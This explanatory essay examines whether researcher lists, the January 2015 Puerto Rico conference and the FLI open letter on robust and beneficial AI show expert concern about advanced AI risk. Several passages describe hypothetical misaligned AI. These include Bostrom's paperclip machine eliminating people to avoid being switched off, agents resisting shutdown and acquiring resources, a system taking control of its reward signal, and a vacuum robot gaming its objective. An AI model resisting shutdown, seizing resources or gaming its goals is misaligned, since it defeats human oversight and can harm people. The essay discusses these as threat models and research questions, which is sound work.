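# Lists of concerned AI researchers and the 2015 open letter as evidence of expert opinion

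## What was in dispute, and what a researcher could be said to agree with

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science concerned with machines that do tasks that people need intelligence to do, such as translating a text or planning a route. Since the field's early decades, a few people have asked what would happen if such machines surpassed their makers. The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic answer in 1965. He argued that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than any human at intellectual work could design a still better machine, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

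In 2014 this old speculation became a public controversy, much of it over whether people who work on AI thought it might be dangerous or only outsiders did. Those who feared advanced AI pointed to lists of researchers who shared their fear, an open letter that thousands signed, and a conference that leaders of the field attended. The strength of this evidence depends on what a researcher had to agree with to be listed, sign or attend.

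### The warnings of 2014 and the reply to them

Much of the argument went back to *Superintelligence* (2014), a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Superintelligence* argued that machines would reach human-level intelligence and then go on to superintelligence, meaning they would be far better than the best humans in practically every intellectual field. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, summarised the rest of his reasoning in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. On his account, the step from human level to far beyond it could be very quick and could produce one extremely powerful agent whose objectives conflict with human interests, and humanity could die out as a result.

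Bostrom's best-known illustration is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. On Oxford University Press's website, he explained that getting rid of people would serve that goal because nobody could then switch the machine off, and because the atoms in human bodies could be made into more paperclips. He thought most other goals would have similar implications, and that the hard part is to find a goal that would truly be good for people and then a way to build it in. Open Philanthropy's staff added that the danger in such stories is that the machine forcefully pursues the precise but flawed goal its makers programmed, not that it misunderstands them.

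*The Philosopher of Doomsday* (The New Yorker, 2015) described the book as a dense meditation that had, oddly, become a best-seller. Elon Musk, the head of the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, recommended it on Twitter on 3 August 2014 and wrote that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (Pasick, 2014) reprinted the posts. In October, at a symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Musk said that AI might be the "biggest existential threat" to mankind and that with it "we are summoning the demon" (Kedmey, 2014, *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*).

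The physicist Stephen Hawking followed in December, in an interview reported in the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*. Asked about the new software that helped him speak, he replied that full AI "could spell the end of the human race", because it would redesign itself ever faster while people, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete. In January 2015 Bill Gates, the founder of Microsoft, voiced his own concern when answering a question on Reddit.

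The reply came within days, in Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015). The journalist Erik Sofge questioned several people who worked on machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data. He wrote that he had picked them for their research history, not for opinions they had already published. He concluded that "genuine A.I. researchers" were not worried about superintelligence sneaking up on them, now or in the future. Ramez Naam, who had managed AI researchers but was not one himself, made the argument most plainly that May. In Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015), he observed that Musk, Hawking and Gates were not AI researchers and had not, as far as he knew, worked substantially with AI. He quoted four experts who played down the danger.

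To people who had worried about AI for years, the standard for being taken seriously seemed to keep changing. Scott Alexander recalled in *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, on his blog Slate Star Codex, that around 2007 critics usually said to come back when anyone but internet crackpots believed AI was a risk. Once famous physicists and businessmen believed it, critics said that no real expert in the field did. Alexander answered Naam with his own list of researchers. Neither he nor Naam disputed that researchers' opinions were worth having.

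Naam was right about the three men he named, but his sentence would have been wrong as a description of everyone who had given a warning. On 1 May 2014, months before Musk's posts, Hawking and three co-authors wrote in *The Independent* that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last, "unless we learn how to avoid the risks". Two of the co-authors, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, were physicists. The third, Stuart Russell, was a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard textbook on AI. The newspaper put Hawking's name in the headline.

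### What the field's own panel had concluded

Two of the sceptics Naam quoted, Oren Etzioni and Andrew Ng, had served on a panel about these questions, the Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures of 2008–09. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scholarly society, lists twenty-five members of the panel. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then AAAI's president, commissioned the study and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell. Members talked by email and telephone for months, then met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had debated the hazards of recombinant DNA in 1975.

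The interim report *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) summarised the panel's findings. One subgroup had considered the fears expressed by laypeople and science-fiction writers. The panel was generally sceptical about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" (a popular name for the moment when machine progress escapes human control) and any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. The subgroup suggested outreach to tell people how unlikely the radical outcomes were. The members nevertheless agreed that more research would be valuable on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems, to minimise unexpected outcomes. Some also wanted work to define "intelligence explosion" properly, to help judge how likely one was.

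A group of leading researchers doubted the danger and endorsed research in the same paragraph. Someone could accurately quote the first half as evidence that experts were calm, or the second half as evidence that they were concerned.

The verdict is also a limited measure of opinion, because it describes the "overall" mood of invited members and the chairs did not report how many held each view. At least one member held a very different view. Alexander quotes a conversation in which David McAllester, who led the subgroup on control, said that machines would definitely outthink humans eventually and could do so within a couple of decades.

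The panel's verdict was also about five years old by 2015. In *Intelligence Explosion*, his slides for the January 2015 conference, Selman recalled that the panel had favored careful study but saw "no high urgency". Warnings at the time came from outside AI, and the panel's members found them alarmist. Five years later, he saw a change of sentiment among "a good fraction" of AI researchers. He attributed it mainly to machines starting to see and hear after half a century of work, which meant that planning and reasoning methods that had always assumed perception could finally run on real input. He added that researchers had reached no consensus on what to do about it.

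### Four claims under one heading

"Do AI researchers agree that AI is dangerous?" bundles together several questions. At least four separate claims were in play:

- The research claim: research on making AI systems robust and beneficial is worth doing.
- The possibility claim: machines may come to exceed humans in general intelligence.
- The danger claim: such machines could cause a catastrophe, with a probability too high to ignore.
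- The urgency claim: work on that danger should begin now.

Anyone who accepts the urgency claim must accept the danger claim, and anyone who accepts the danger claim must accept the possibility claim. The reverse is not true in either case. A person can accept the research claim without accepting any of the others, because AI systems far below human level can also fail and hurt people.

Two invented researchers show how someone can accept one claim and reject another. Weber tests software for driverless cars. She accepts the research claim because she has watched the software misread road signs in fog and wants much more research on robust systems. She rejects the possibility claim because she thinks general intelligence would take ideas that nobody has, and she sees no good reason to expect machines ever to possess it. Costa is sure that machines will overtake people some day. He accepts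 the danger claim because he puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in twenty, which he considers far too high to ignore. But he rejects the urgency claim because he believes that safety work done today would be wasted, since nobody knows how those machines will be built.

If both were asked to sign a statement in favour of research on robust and beneficial AI, Weber would sign at once. Costa might well decline, even though he is much more frightened than she is. A reader who treated the signatures as a list of worried researchers would then include Weber and miss Costa.

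Horvitz comes close to being a real Weber, though he was more open about the long term. In 2014 he helped set up a hundred-year programme of studies at Stanford. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he listed loss of control among the topics to study and wrote that anxieties about it need attention "even if they are unwarranted". Studies might show that the feared outcomes were infeasible, or how to make them less likely. In an interview quoted in The Week's *Bill Gates*, he said of loss of control, "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen."

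A researcher who says "I don't think it will happen" may or may not be rejecting the danger claim. Someone can accept that claim without expecting a catastrophe, as long as they think the chance is too high to ignore, and people put that threshold in different places. Bostrom wrote that an intelligence explosion would deserve the utmost seriousness even if it had only a moderately small probability. The researcher may mean one chance in ten or one in a billion, and readers can't tell which from that sentence alone.

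Some of the sceptical quotations address none of the four claims. Naam quoted Ng as saying that most people he talked to did not think the field was on a path to "sentience and consciousness", and the computer scientist Michael Littman as dismissing predictions of computers "suddenly waking up and turning on us". None of the claims is about consciousness, and the paperclip machine would not need to be conscious. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small non-profit in Berkeley focused on the risk, had made this point in December 2014 in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*. He described the worry as a machine wiping people out as a side effect of using all available resources for its goal. Littman could have agreed with Muehlhauser without withdrawing his remark.

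The *Independent* article argued that no physical law stops matter from computing better than a brain does, that the result might be the worst thing ever to happen to humanity, and that hardly anyone outside a few non-profit institutes was doing serious research on it. Russell co-wrote the article with three others, so he had publicly endorsed all three claims, about possibility, danger and urgency.

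### Early dates and serious concern are different things

None of the four claims contains a date, and a person can fear superintelligence without expecting it soon. Bostrom is an example. He and the philosopher Vincent Müller asked several groups of experts when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The median answers, which Bostrom reports in *Superintelligence*, gave a 50% probability by 2040 and a 90% probability by 2075. Bostrom thought these answers gave too little probability to later dates. He considered 10% too low for the chance that such machines would still not exist in 2075, or even in 2100.

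His concern was based on what he expected to happen after human-level AI arrived. He thought superintelligence was more likely to follow soon afterward than the respondents did, and he gave more weight than they did to extremely good and extremely bad outcomes.

The BBC's report on Hawking contains the opposite case. Rollo Carpenter, who created the conversational program Cleverbot, believed that full AI would come within the next few decades. Judged by that date alone, he would seem more alarmed than Bostrom. But he expected people to stay in charge of it "for a decently long time" and was betting on a good result, although he granted that such a machine might conceivably destroy us.

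The confusion mattered in 2016, when Etzioni asked fellow researchers when superintelligence would arrive and took the answer "more than 25 years" to mean that they saw no threat. Russell had given that answer. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, he and the political scientist Allan Dafoe objected that by the same logic one should ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change.

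The expected date of human-level AI does bear on the urgency claim, but only together with an estimate of how long the safety work would take. If the work needs forty years and the machines are fifty years away, it has to start within ten years. If the machines are three centuries away, waiting is much less risky. Muehlhauser, for example, wrote that he and Bostrom both expected human-level AI later than AI scientists tended to, but wanted research to start anyway because they thought it would need several decades. A quotation that puts human-level AI far in the future is therefore weak evidence about the speaker's concern unless the speaker also says how long preparation would take.

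### Why ask AI researchers, and what they are experts in

A layperson has good reason to care what specialists think about this. The arguments concern machines that nobody had built and depend on several uncertain steps, and a clever amateur can make either side sound convincing. Even Open Philanthropy, a professional funder, relied on expert opinion. Its staff knew the case for worry, and when they began investigating it, they concentrated on why mainstream computer scientists had engaged with it so little. If the case was sound, that lack of engagement needed explaining, because computer scientists were the people best placed to check it.

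An economist writing on Econlib, who admitted to being ignorant about AI, drew a different lesson from the opposing lists of very clever people. In economics, long lists of experts on both sides of a question, such as the minimum wage, are a sign that nobody knows enough to settle it. If the same was true of a threat to human existence, the economist saw that as a reason in itself to be "very worried". This inference works only if the people on the two lists disagree about the same claim, and in this debate they often did not.

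Sofge assumed that the people who build AI systems are the ones who would know, and on some matters they plainly are. Someone who trains these systems every day knows better than a physicist or a carmaker where they fail and which promised abilities they lack. When builders told Sofge in 2015 that their machines were nowhere near human intelligence, they were describing their own work.

Muehlhauser pointed out that AI scientists are experts at building practical systems, not at long-term prediction, and that their record of predicting AI progress was mixed at best. Bostrom noted errors in both directions. Surprisingly simple programs turned out to be enough for chess, and people who said machines would "never" do certain things were repeatedly wrong. More often, though, researchers underestimated how hard it would be to make a system work reliably in the real world. Selman's slides contain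 a more recent example. The field had not predicted the success of deep neural networks, the main technical advance of those years, and many researchers had moved away from neural networks before it came. Dafoe and Russell cited Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist alive in 1933, who that year dismissed the extraction of energy from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction less than twenty-four hours later. One such case is weak evidence about experts in general, but it shows that even a very distinguished scientist can be wrong about what is possible in his own field.

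Predicting what superintelligence would do to the world takes yet another kind of knowledge, and probably no one had much of it. Bostrom (2015), in *A Difficult Topic*, complained that many senior intellectuals did not know the recent work on superintelligence and judged it by film clichés. But the conclusions of that work had never been tested, so knowing it is a weaker credential than a neurologist's knowledge of strokes.

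Researchers also had interests that could affect what they said publicly. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, feared that talk of extreme danger might lead "crazy people" to target AI researchers, according to Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity* (2015). The article adds that such talk could drive away investors and students. Bostrom quotes Nils Nilsson, a veteran of the field, on an older motive. Nilsson thought a concern for "respectability" had made his colleagues timid about human-level AI. Both motives would tend to keep worried researchers quiet. But people whose careers depended on the risk, including Bostrom and Muehlhauser, had reason to want it taken seriously.

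These doubts weaken both sides' lists. If building AI does not qualify Ng to say that superintelligence is no threat, it does not qualify Russell to say that it is one either. Each man's argument has to be judged on its merits. Researchers' opinions are still evidence against the 2015 reply that nobody who understood the technology was worried, because that was a claim about people.

### Four kinds of evidence

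People who wanted to answer or defend that reply had four ways to find out what researchers thought. An invited meeting shows which researchers were willing to spend time on the subject, and with whom. A signed letter shows who would endorse a particular text. Thousands signed the open letter on robust and beneficial AI that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014, published in January 2015. A compiled list, in which an author gathers named researchers and their statements, shows whether any respected researcher holds a view. Only a survey, which puts the same questions to a defined group, can show how common the view is, and only if the people who reply resemble those who do not.

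A single name refutes the reply that no real AI researcher was worried, and Russell's was in print a year before Naam wrote. A claim that most researchers were worried, or that most were not, also requires knowing the number of experts from whom the names came. Grace (2017) drew this distinction from experience in *AI hopes and fears in numbers*. She could learn from a good collection of quotations that worry was no longer a fringe view, but she could not see how opinion was distributed without knowing how many names there were in total and which were more likely to be published. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025), which reports their survey of a decade earlier, gives its purpose as finding out how opinion was distributed, since some people were concerned while others ignored the matter or took it for science fiction.

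## The Puerto Rico conference of January 2015 and what attendance shows

The conference for which Selman made his slides, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", ran from 2 to 5 January 2015 at a hotel in San Juan, Puerto Rico. Its host was Max Tegmark, one of the physicists who had written the *Independent* article with Russell and Hawking. *The Doomsday Invention*, Khatchadourian's (2015) New Yorker profile of Bostrom, quotes Tegmark as saying that the guests were not usually found in the same room, and that someone had advised him to put Valium in their drinks to prevent fistfights.

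### The organisers and their guests

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) wanted the meeting to identify research directions that would help people get the most from AI while avoiding pitfalls, according to its *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). The same document lists a scientific organising committee of eleven, nine of whom worked in AI. The nine included Russell, Selman, Horvitz, Peter Norvig of Google (who wrote the standard textbook with Russell) and the three founders of DeepMind, a London company trying to build general AI, which Google had bought a year earlier. Joining the organising committee is a stronger sign of interest than attending the meeting.

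FLI, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, provided the money and organisational support. Tallinn had co-founded both organisations, so the three backers were not independent. He said openly in his conference talk that almost no influential people paid attention to the subject when he first took it up, and that the arguments needed "reputational support" to convince people who judge an argument by who makes it. He joked that the Cambridge centre's main contribution had been an answer to the question "existential risks? says who?" He had also invested in DeepMind and in Vicarious, a Californian AI company, partly so that he could talk to their staff about safety, and he said DeepMind had been instrumental in organising the meeting.

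A backer with that strategy had good reason to bring eminent people together. Those who came were still eminent, but their meeting did not reflect a spontaneous shift of opinion in the field.

Attendance was by invitation. The Future of Humanity Institute (2015), Bostrom's institute at Oxford, described its researcher Anders Sandberg as an "invited participant". FLI's conference page does not give the criteria for choosing guests or the number who declined, and the number of refusals affects what attendance shows. If about 30 of 35 invited AI researchers came, nearly everyone FLI approached was willing to discuss the subject, but if FLI invited 200, most stayed away.

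The guests themselves are easier to count. A booklet for participants, the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015), contains 77 short biographies, which fall roughly into three groups:

- 31 people worked in AI, as professors, company researchers, founders of AI companies or graduate students. Russell, Selman, Richard Sutton, Tom Mitchell and Ilya Sutskever were among them.
- 23 already worked on advanced AI risk or on threats to humanity more generally, or helped to run or fund organisations that did. Bostrom, Muehlhauser, Grace and Tallinn belong here.
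- 23 were others: economists, lawyers, philosophers, investors, Google executives and Elon Musk.

Some of these placements are debatable. At least four of the 31 had taken up the subject before they arrived: Russell, his student Nicholas Hay, Bill Hibbard, who had written a book called *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, and Richard Mallah, a member of FLI. Under any reasonable classification, though, AI researchers were a minority of the guests. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015), published that month, put the attendance at roughly 70 "researchers", which is about right for the total but misleading if read as 70 AI researchers.

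The booklet is an inexact record of who came. FLI's caption to the group photograph names 79 people, 72 of whom have biographies in the booklet. Thirty of the 31 AI people are in the photograph, so the count for that group is fairly reliable. Horvitz and Norvig are in neither the photograph nor the biographies, although both were on the organising committee.

FLI's descriptions of the guests also became slightly exaggerated. Galef (2015), in *AI Conference*, a notice FLI posted six days after the meeting, wrote that it had brought together "many of the world's leading AI builders". By October the institute's page had dropped the words "many of", which made the description inaccurate. Neither the booklet nor the caption includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun or Yoshua Bengio, the three researchers most closely associated with deep learning. Both also omit Etzioni and Ng, veterans of the 2009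 panel whom Naam quoted as sceptics in May 2015.

### Three days of sessions

On Saturday morning, Ryan Calo gave an overview of law, Erik Brynjolfsson of economics, Sutton of how and when people might create human-level AI, and Russell of the long-term future. Four sessions of about three hours each followed over the next two days, most with a few twenty-minute talks and then a panel. The early afternoons were for "free play", the programme's term, and small discussion groups on the beach.

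The first of these sessions, late on Saturday, dealt with jobs and the economy. Andrew McAfee of MIT, James Manyika of the consultancy McKinsey and Michael Osborne of Oxford discussed how to gain the economic benefits of AI without damaging the labour market. On Sunday morning Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Dileep George of Vicarious and Mitchell, who had founded the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon, discussed whether, when and how human-level AI would arrive. The question of what such machines would then do was left for the four o'clock session, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?". Monday morning covered law and ethics, mainly who should be liable when autonomous systems fail. According to the programme, the makers of driverless cars would face 16,000 lawsuits, rather than receive thanks, if their cars halved the 32,000 annual road deaths in the United States.

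Weber, the hypothetical driverless-car tester who accepts the research claim but rejects the possibility claim, could have attended the conference just for that Monday session. Only one of the four sessions was mainly about the danger claim.

Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk gave the talks in the intelligence-explosion session. The panel included Shane Legg of DeepMind, Murray Shanahan of Imperial College, the science-fiction author and computer scientist Vernor Vinge, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Three of the four speakers, Musk, Bostrom and Tallinn, had publicly warned of the danger, and Vinge had written in 1993 that superhuman AI would end "the human era", so the session was not a debate between believers and deniers, even though its title was a question. Selman expressed the most doubt, and his slides can be compared directly with Bostrom's.

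In *The Road Ahead*, Bostrom separated two questions that people often confuse: how long machines will take to reach human level, and how long they will then take to become far more capable than people. He said the second step could take minutes or days, months or years, or decades or centuries. As in *Superintelligence*, he thought it might be rather quick, and he warned that things could easily go wrong in ways that are not obvious. He asked his audience to recognise that a problem existed and was not trivial, and to care enough about the outcome. His more modest practical requests were for theoretical work on controlling a superintelligence, safety experts whom AI developers could hire, and more trust between the two communities.

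Selman shared much of this outlook in his slides. He expected that combining existing techniques would be a "game changer", and he listed research opportunities in making AI systems safe. He was less sure what the field could agree to do. The biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 faced immediate risks to themselves and the public, and physical containment dealt with a good part of those risks. AI researchers had no equally convenient measure. Selman thought they might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but that it would be much harder to restrict the underlying technologies, such as face recognition, which already existed. He saw more promise in building safeguards into AI systems, such as provable limits on what a system can do or a separate program that monitors it while it runs. He also listed unsolved problems, such as common sense. A person who reads that a large ball crashed through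 a table because "it" was made of Styrofoam knows at once that "it" means the table, but machines in 2015 generally could not determine this.

Both speakers accepted the research claim and took the possibility claim seriously. Bostrom also asserted the danger claim, while Selman left the size of the danger open in his slides. Their views were much closer than the session's title suggests.

### Opinion in the room

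The nearest thing to a measurement is a poll of the AI researchers who attended. The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* gives their median answer for when human-level AI would be at least 50% likely as 2045, with some researchers guessing hundreds of years or more. It does not give the number of people who answered. For a rough comparison, Bostrom's slides show that the medians for the same probability ranged from 2040 to 2050 across the four groups he and Müller had surveyed. The San Juan median was in the middle of that range. This is some evidence that FLI had not invited mostly people who expected human-level AI unusually soon, though Bostrom and Müller's groups may also have been skewed.

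Like any forecast of dates, the poll bears on the possibility claim and says almost nothing about danger.

The only evidence of attitudes to the danger comes from individuals' recollections, which differ. Tegmark told Khatchadourian that by the time of Bostrom's session "people were ready to listen to each other". Sandberg (2015) wrote in *Artificial intelligence*, later that month, that in his experience there was no big split between people who worked on AI and people who worked on its safety, since they roughly wanted the same thing. He suspected a wider gap between those who studied remote theoretical problems and those who worked on present applications. Tallinn, however, told the audience in his talk that there was "a long way still to go" in joining the two communities, and complained of about a dozen "knee-jerk statements" against AI safety that their colleagues kept repeating.

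Selman sounded different again when Popular Science interviewed him within days of the conference. He said superintelligence was one angle people could worry about, "but it's not that big of a worry for us". He thought a few people might study the intelligence explosion, much as theoretical physicists calculate the effects of a cosmic cataclysm. Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of FLI, was alarmed that reporters had focused on superintelligence when the organisers wanted to show a community of responsible people.

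These accounts contradict each other less than they seem to, because Tegmark described manners, Sandberg described goals, and Selman described how much he worried. But the differences follow the speakers' positions. Tegmark was the host and Sandberg worked for Bostrom, so both had reason to report harmony, whereas Selman was trying to calm the press. By "us", Selman may have meant AI researchers in general or only those he knew best, and he had no vote or poll on the question to report.

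Some guests were clearly unconvinced that human-level AI was near. Tomaso Poggio of MIT, who sits in the front of the group photograph, had said in October 2014 that machines able to describe the content of an image would need another cycle of basic research, lasting at least twenty years. Google announced such a system a month later. When Khatchadourian asked him about it, Poggio said that the system only associated objects with words and did not understand what it saw. Mitchell, by contrast, told Khatchadourian that he no longer felt, as he had twenty-five years earlier, that there were "gaping holes" in what the field knew.

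The same caution about attendance applies to FLI's later meetings. The New York Times' *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018) reports that both LeCun and Etzioni attended the institute's private gathering at Asilomar in 2017. Etzioni had argued in print only the year before that researchers saw no threat from superintelligence, and his attendance does not show that he had changed his mind.

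Open Philanthropy's staff paused their own investigation of AI risk when they heard about the conference, and attended it as part of a wider search for sophisticated arguments that the risks were not worth preparing for. They found the arguments they had encountered largely unconvincing. Their judgment carries some weight because they were looking for the other side's best case. But the conference was a poor place to find it, since Etzioni and Ng were absent and nearly a third of the guests were already committed to reducing AI risk.

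### What people say behind closed doors

FLI admitted no journalists and announced the meeting only afterwards. In January 2015 the organisers would not give Popular Science a complete list of attendees. They invoked the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard at a meeting but not who said it. FLI applied a stricter version, promising not to share anyone's talk or statements without their permission. The conference page links to slides or a text for thirteen of the seventeen talks, but not for those by Hassabis, Musk and two others. It has no record of the panels or the conversations on the beach, where guests would have challenged one another.

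The organisers wanted secrecy so that discussion would be candid, which is a good reason. If concern for respectability or investors kept worried researchers quiet in public, a closed meeting might be the only place to hear them. Russell has reported a gap between private and public statements, though among a different group and years later. At a summit held by the Indian broadcaster NDTV, he said that nearly all the leading chief executives of AI companies had admitted an enormous risk to humanity, that in private they would say "I wish I could stop", and that only Dario Amodei of Anthropic had said it publicly.

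If Russell's account is right, people at the top of the field can be much more worried than their public statements suggest. But his account doesn't show how many of the AI researchers in San Juan were worried, and outsiders have to rely on the word of someone who had argued for the danger claim since 2014. Confidentiality would also hide any scepticism that guests expressed in private. A guest who thought the intelligence explosion was nonsense might have hesitated to say so publicly after a meeting that DeepMind had helped to organise and Tallinn had helped to fund.

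People close to the conference gave differing accounts of how concerned the field was. Tom Dietterich, who attended as AAAI's president, had told the charity evaluator GiveWell in April 2014 that the AI community was concerned about the potential risks of advanced AI to society (*A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014*, GiveWell, 2014). But in *The AI Wars*, written for FLI in December 2015, Conn (2015) judged that "few AI researchers were worried about AI safety" at the start of that year. Dietterich may have had a broader set of risks in mind, such as lost jobs and faulty software. But if Conn was right, the AI researchers who came to San Juan worried were unusual in their field, and the guest list doesn't show what their colleagues thought.

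## What the 2015 open letter says, and how it was signed and reported

On 11 January 2015, six days after the San Juan conference ended, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published an open letter that anyone could sign. The letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, is four paragraphs long and comes with a separate document of research topics. LeCun, Hinton, Bengio and Etzioni, who had apparently not been in San Juan, all signed the letter.

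### The letter, sentence by sentence

The first five of the letter's fifteen sentences describe the field. For about twenty years, AI researchers had concentrated on "intelligent agents", systems that perceive their surroundings and act in them. Intelligence in this sense is roughly the ability to make good decisions. Researchers had combined methods from statistics, control theory and other subjects, with striking results in speech recognition, translation and driverless vehicles. Once such techniques earn money, even small improvements are worth large sums, which attracts more investment. Someone who believes machines will never have general intelligence could agree with all of this, so these sentences support none of the four claims.

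The letter's sixth sentence refers to a "broad consensus" on two points: the field is making steady progress, and AI will probably affect society more in future. Neither point is about danger. FLI's announcement that day, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015), used the stronger phrase "rapid progress".

The seventh sentence is about AI's possible benefits, including an end to disease and poverty. It comes closest to the possibility claim because it adds that nobody can predict what people might achieve once AI tools magnify human intelligence. But a tool can magnify human intelligence without exceeding it, as a pocket calculator does.

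The eighth sentence is the first to support the research claim. It calls for research on how to gain the benefits of AI "while avoiding potential pitfalls". The phrase "potential pitfalls" is the letter's only explicit reference to harm, and it could cover anything from an unfair loan decision to human extinction.

The ninth also supports the research claim, since it calls for work on making AI beneficial to society as well as more capable. The tenth names the AAAI panel of 2008–09 as a forerunner and says that the field had so far worked mostly on techniques that are neutral with respect to purpose. That panel had doubted the danger, so it would be an odd precedent for a letter meant to sound an alarm.

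In the eleventh sentence, the signatories recommend more research to ensure that "increasingly capable" AI systems are robust and beneficial, and add that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". This is the research claim almost word for word. Bostrom could take "increasingly capable" to include superintelligence, while Weber, the invented tester who doubts that general intelligence is possible, could take it to mean next year's driverless cars.

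The twelfth sentence again supports the research claim by referring readers to the attached document for examples of research that can help. The thirteenth and fourteenth state that this research must involve economics, law and philosophy as well as computer science.

In the last sentence, the signatories call the research "both important and timely" and say that people can pursue concrete directions today. Someone who thinks only of the cars already on the road could also consider research on robust systems timely, so agreeing with this sentence doesn't require accepting the urgency claim, which is about the danger from machines that surpass humans.

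So five of the fifteen sentences support the research claim, and the other ten support none of the four claims. The letter does not contain the words "superintelligence", "extinction" or "intelligence explosion", and it contains no request to slow down AI research.

### The attached research priorities

The attachment is far more specific. The version of 23 January 2015 is twelve pages long, and about a third of that is references. Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey, a researcher at Bostrom's institute, wrote the first draft, and many of the conference's guests commented on it. *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) devotes about 55% of its two research sections to short-term questions and about 45% to long-term ones, by a rough count of characters.

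The short-term half starts with questions about economics and law, such as which jobs machines will take over first, whether a basic income would help, who is liable when a driverless car crashes, and whether autonomous weapons can comply with humanitarian law. The rest is computer science under four headings: verification, validity, security and control.

Verification means proving a statement of the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". Even when the proof is correct, the system can do harm if φ is false in the real world, for example if fog hides road signs that the proof assumed were legible. It can also do harm if ψ is the wrong requirement, which is the problem of validity. The drafters' example is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can also empty its container, it will repeatedly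 dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again. This meets the requirement, but the owner should have asked for a clean floor. Bostrom's paperclip machine has the same fault, with much worse consequences.

The long-term half uses the same four headings for much more capable systems:

| Heading | A short-term problem | A long-term problem |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Proving that a driverless car's software meets its requirements | Proving the same of a system that repeatedly rewrites itself |
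| Validity | A vacuum cleaner that dumps dirt so that it can clean it up | A very capable system that takes control of its own reward signal |
| Security | Keeping hackers out of AI systems that do critical work | Building a "container" for a system that might itself do harm |
| Control | Handing a vehicle back to its human driver | Designing a system that will let people switch it off |

This arrangement presents the remote problems as harder versions of familiar engineering ones, which helps explain how people who disagreed about superintelligence could endorse the same project.

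Some researchers aim to build systems that surpass people at most cognitive tasks. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark argue that if the chance of success in the foreseeable future is more than negligible, some extra research on the long-term problems is already worth doing, and that few researchers would insist the chance is negligible. They compare the research to home insurance, which makes sense even though the house will probably never burn down.

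The comparison leaves out a step. A homeowner insures against fire, which is a harm, but the drafters are discussing the probability that researchers will succeed in building a very capable system, which might turn out well. The probability of catastrophe is the chance of success multiplied by the chance that success leads to catastrophe. If success has a one in two chance, and one success in ten would end in catastrophe, the risk is one in twenty. If only one success in a million would end that way, the risk is one in two million, and the case for insurance is much weaker. The drafters give no figure for the second factor. A reader can therefore accept their premise, and with it a weak form of the possibility claim, without accepting the danger claim.

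The drafters come closer to the danger claim in their discussion of control. They write that a system choosing the best actions for a task would rationally avoid being switched off or repurposed, since either would stop it from finishing. They also report an argument that such systems would tend to acquire resources, because resources are useful for almost any goal. The paperclip machine is lethal because of these two tendencies. But the drafters conclude only that the first "could become problematic" and the second "could lead to undesired consequences".

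The long-term half ends with a passage on superintelligence and the intelligence explosion, which makes up about 6% of the text and is more than half quotation. The drafters note that other projects have called research on these subjects potentially valuable. They then quote the AAAI panel, beginning with its "overall skepticism", and Horvitz's plan for the Stanford study, in which he asks whether superintelligent systems could escape control and threaten humanity. They do not say how likely they think either outcome is, and add only that further research could extend or criticise the work of groups such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

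However, the 6% figure could also mislead in the other direction. Most of the long-term half is about machines that would be hard to control because they were so general and capable, even where it doesn't use the word "superintelligence". Someone who read the whole attachment would have read much of Bostrom's argument in the mild language of a research plan.

### Whether a signature covers the attachment

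The drafters later treated the signatures as support for the attached research priorities document. In a revised version of it, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) wrote that the letter had gathered over 8,000 signatures "in support of the research priorities outlined here". At least one signatory seems to have seen it the same way. In *Striking the Balance on Artificial Intelligence*, Tilli (2015) described the letter as asking for a change and linked to the priorities document to show which one. But she worked at Bostrom's institute, so she was hardly a typical signatory.

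The letter's wording supports a weaker reading. Its signatories agree that the attachment gives "many examples" of research that can help, but they can believe this and still think some of the items listed are a waste of time. Weber could sign because of the section on verifying driverless cars and regard the pages on self-rewriting systems as harmless speculation.

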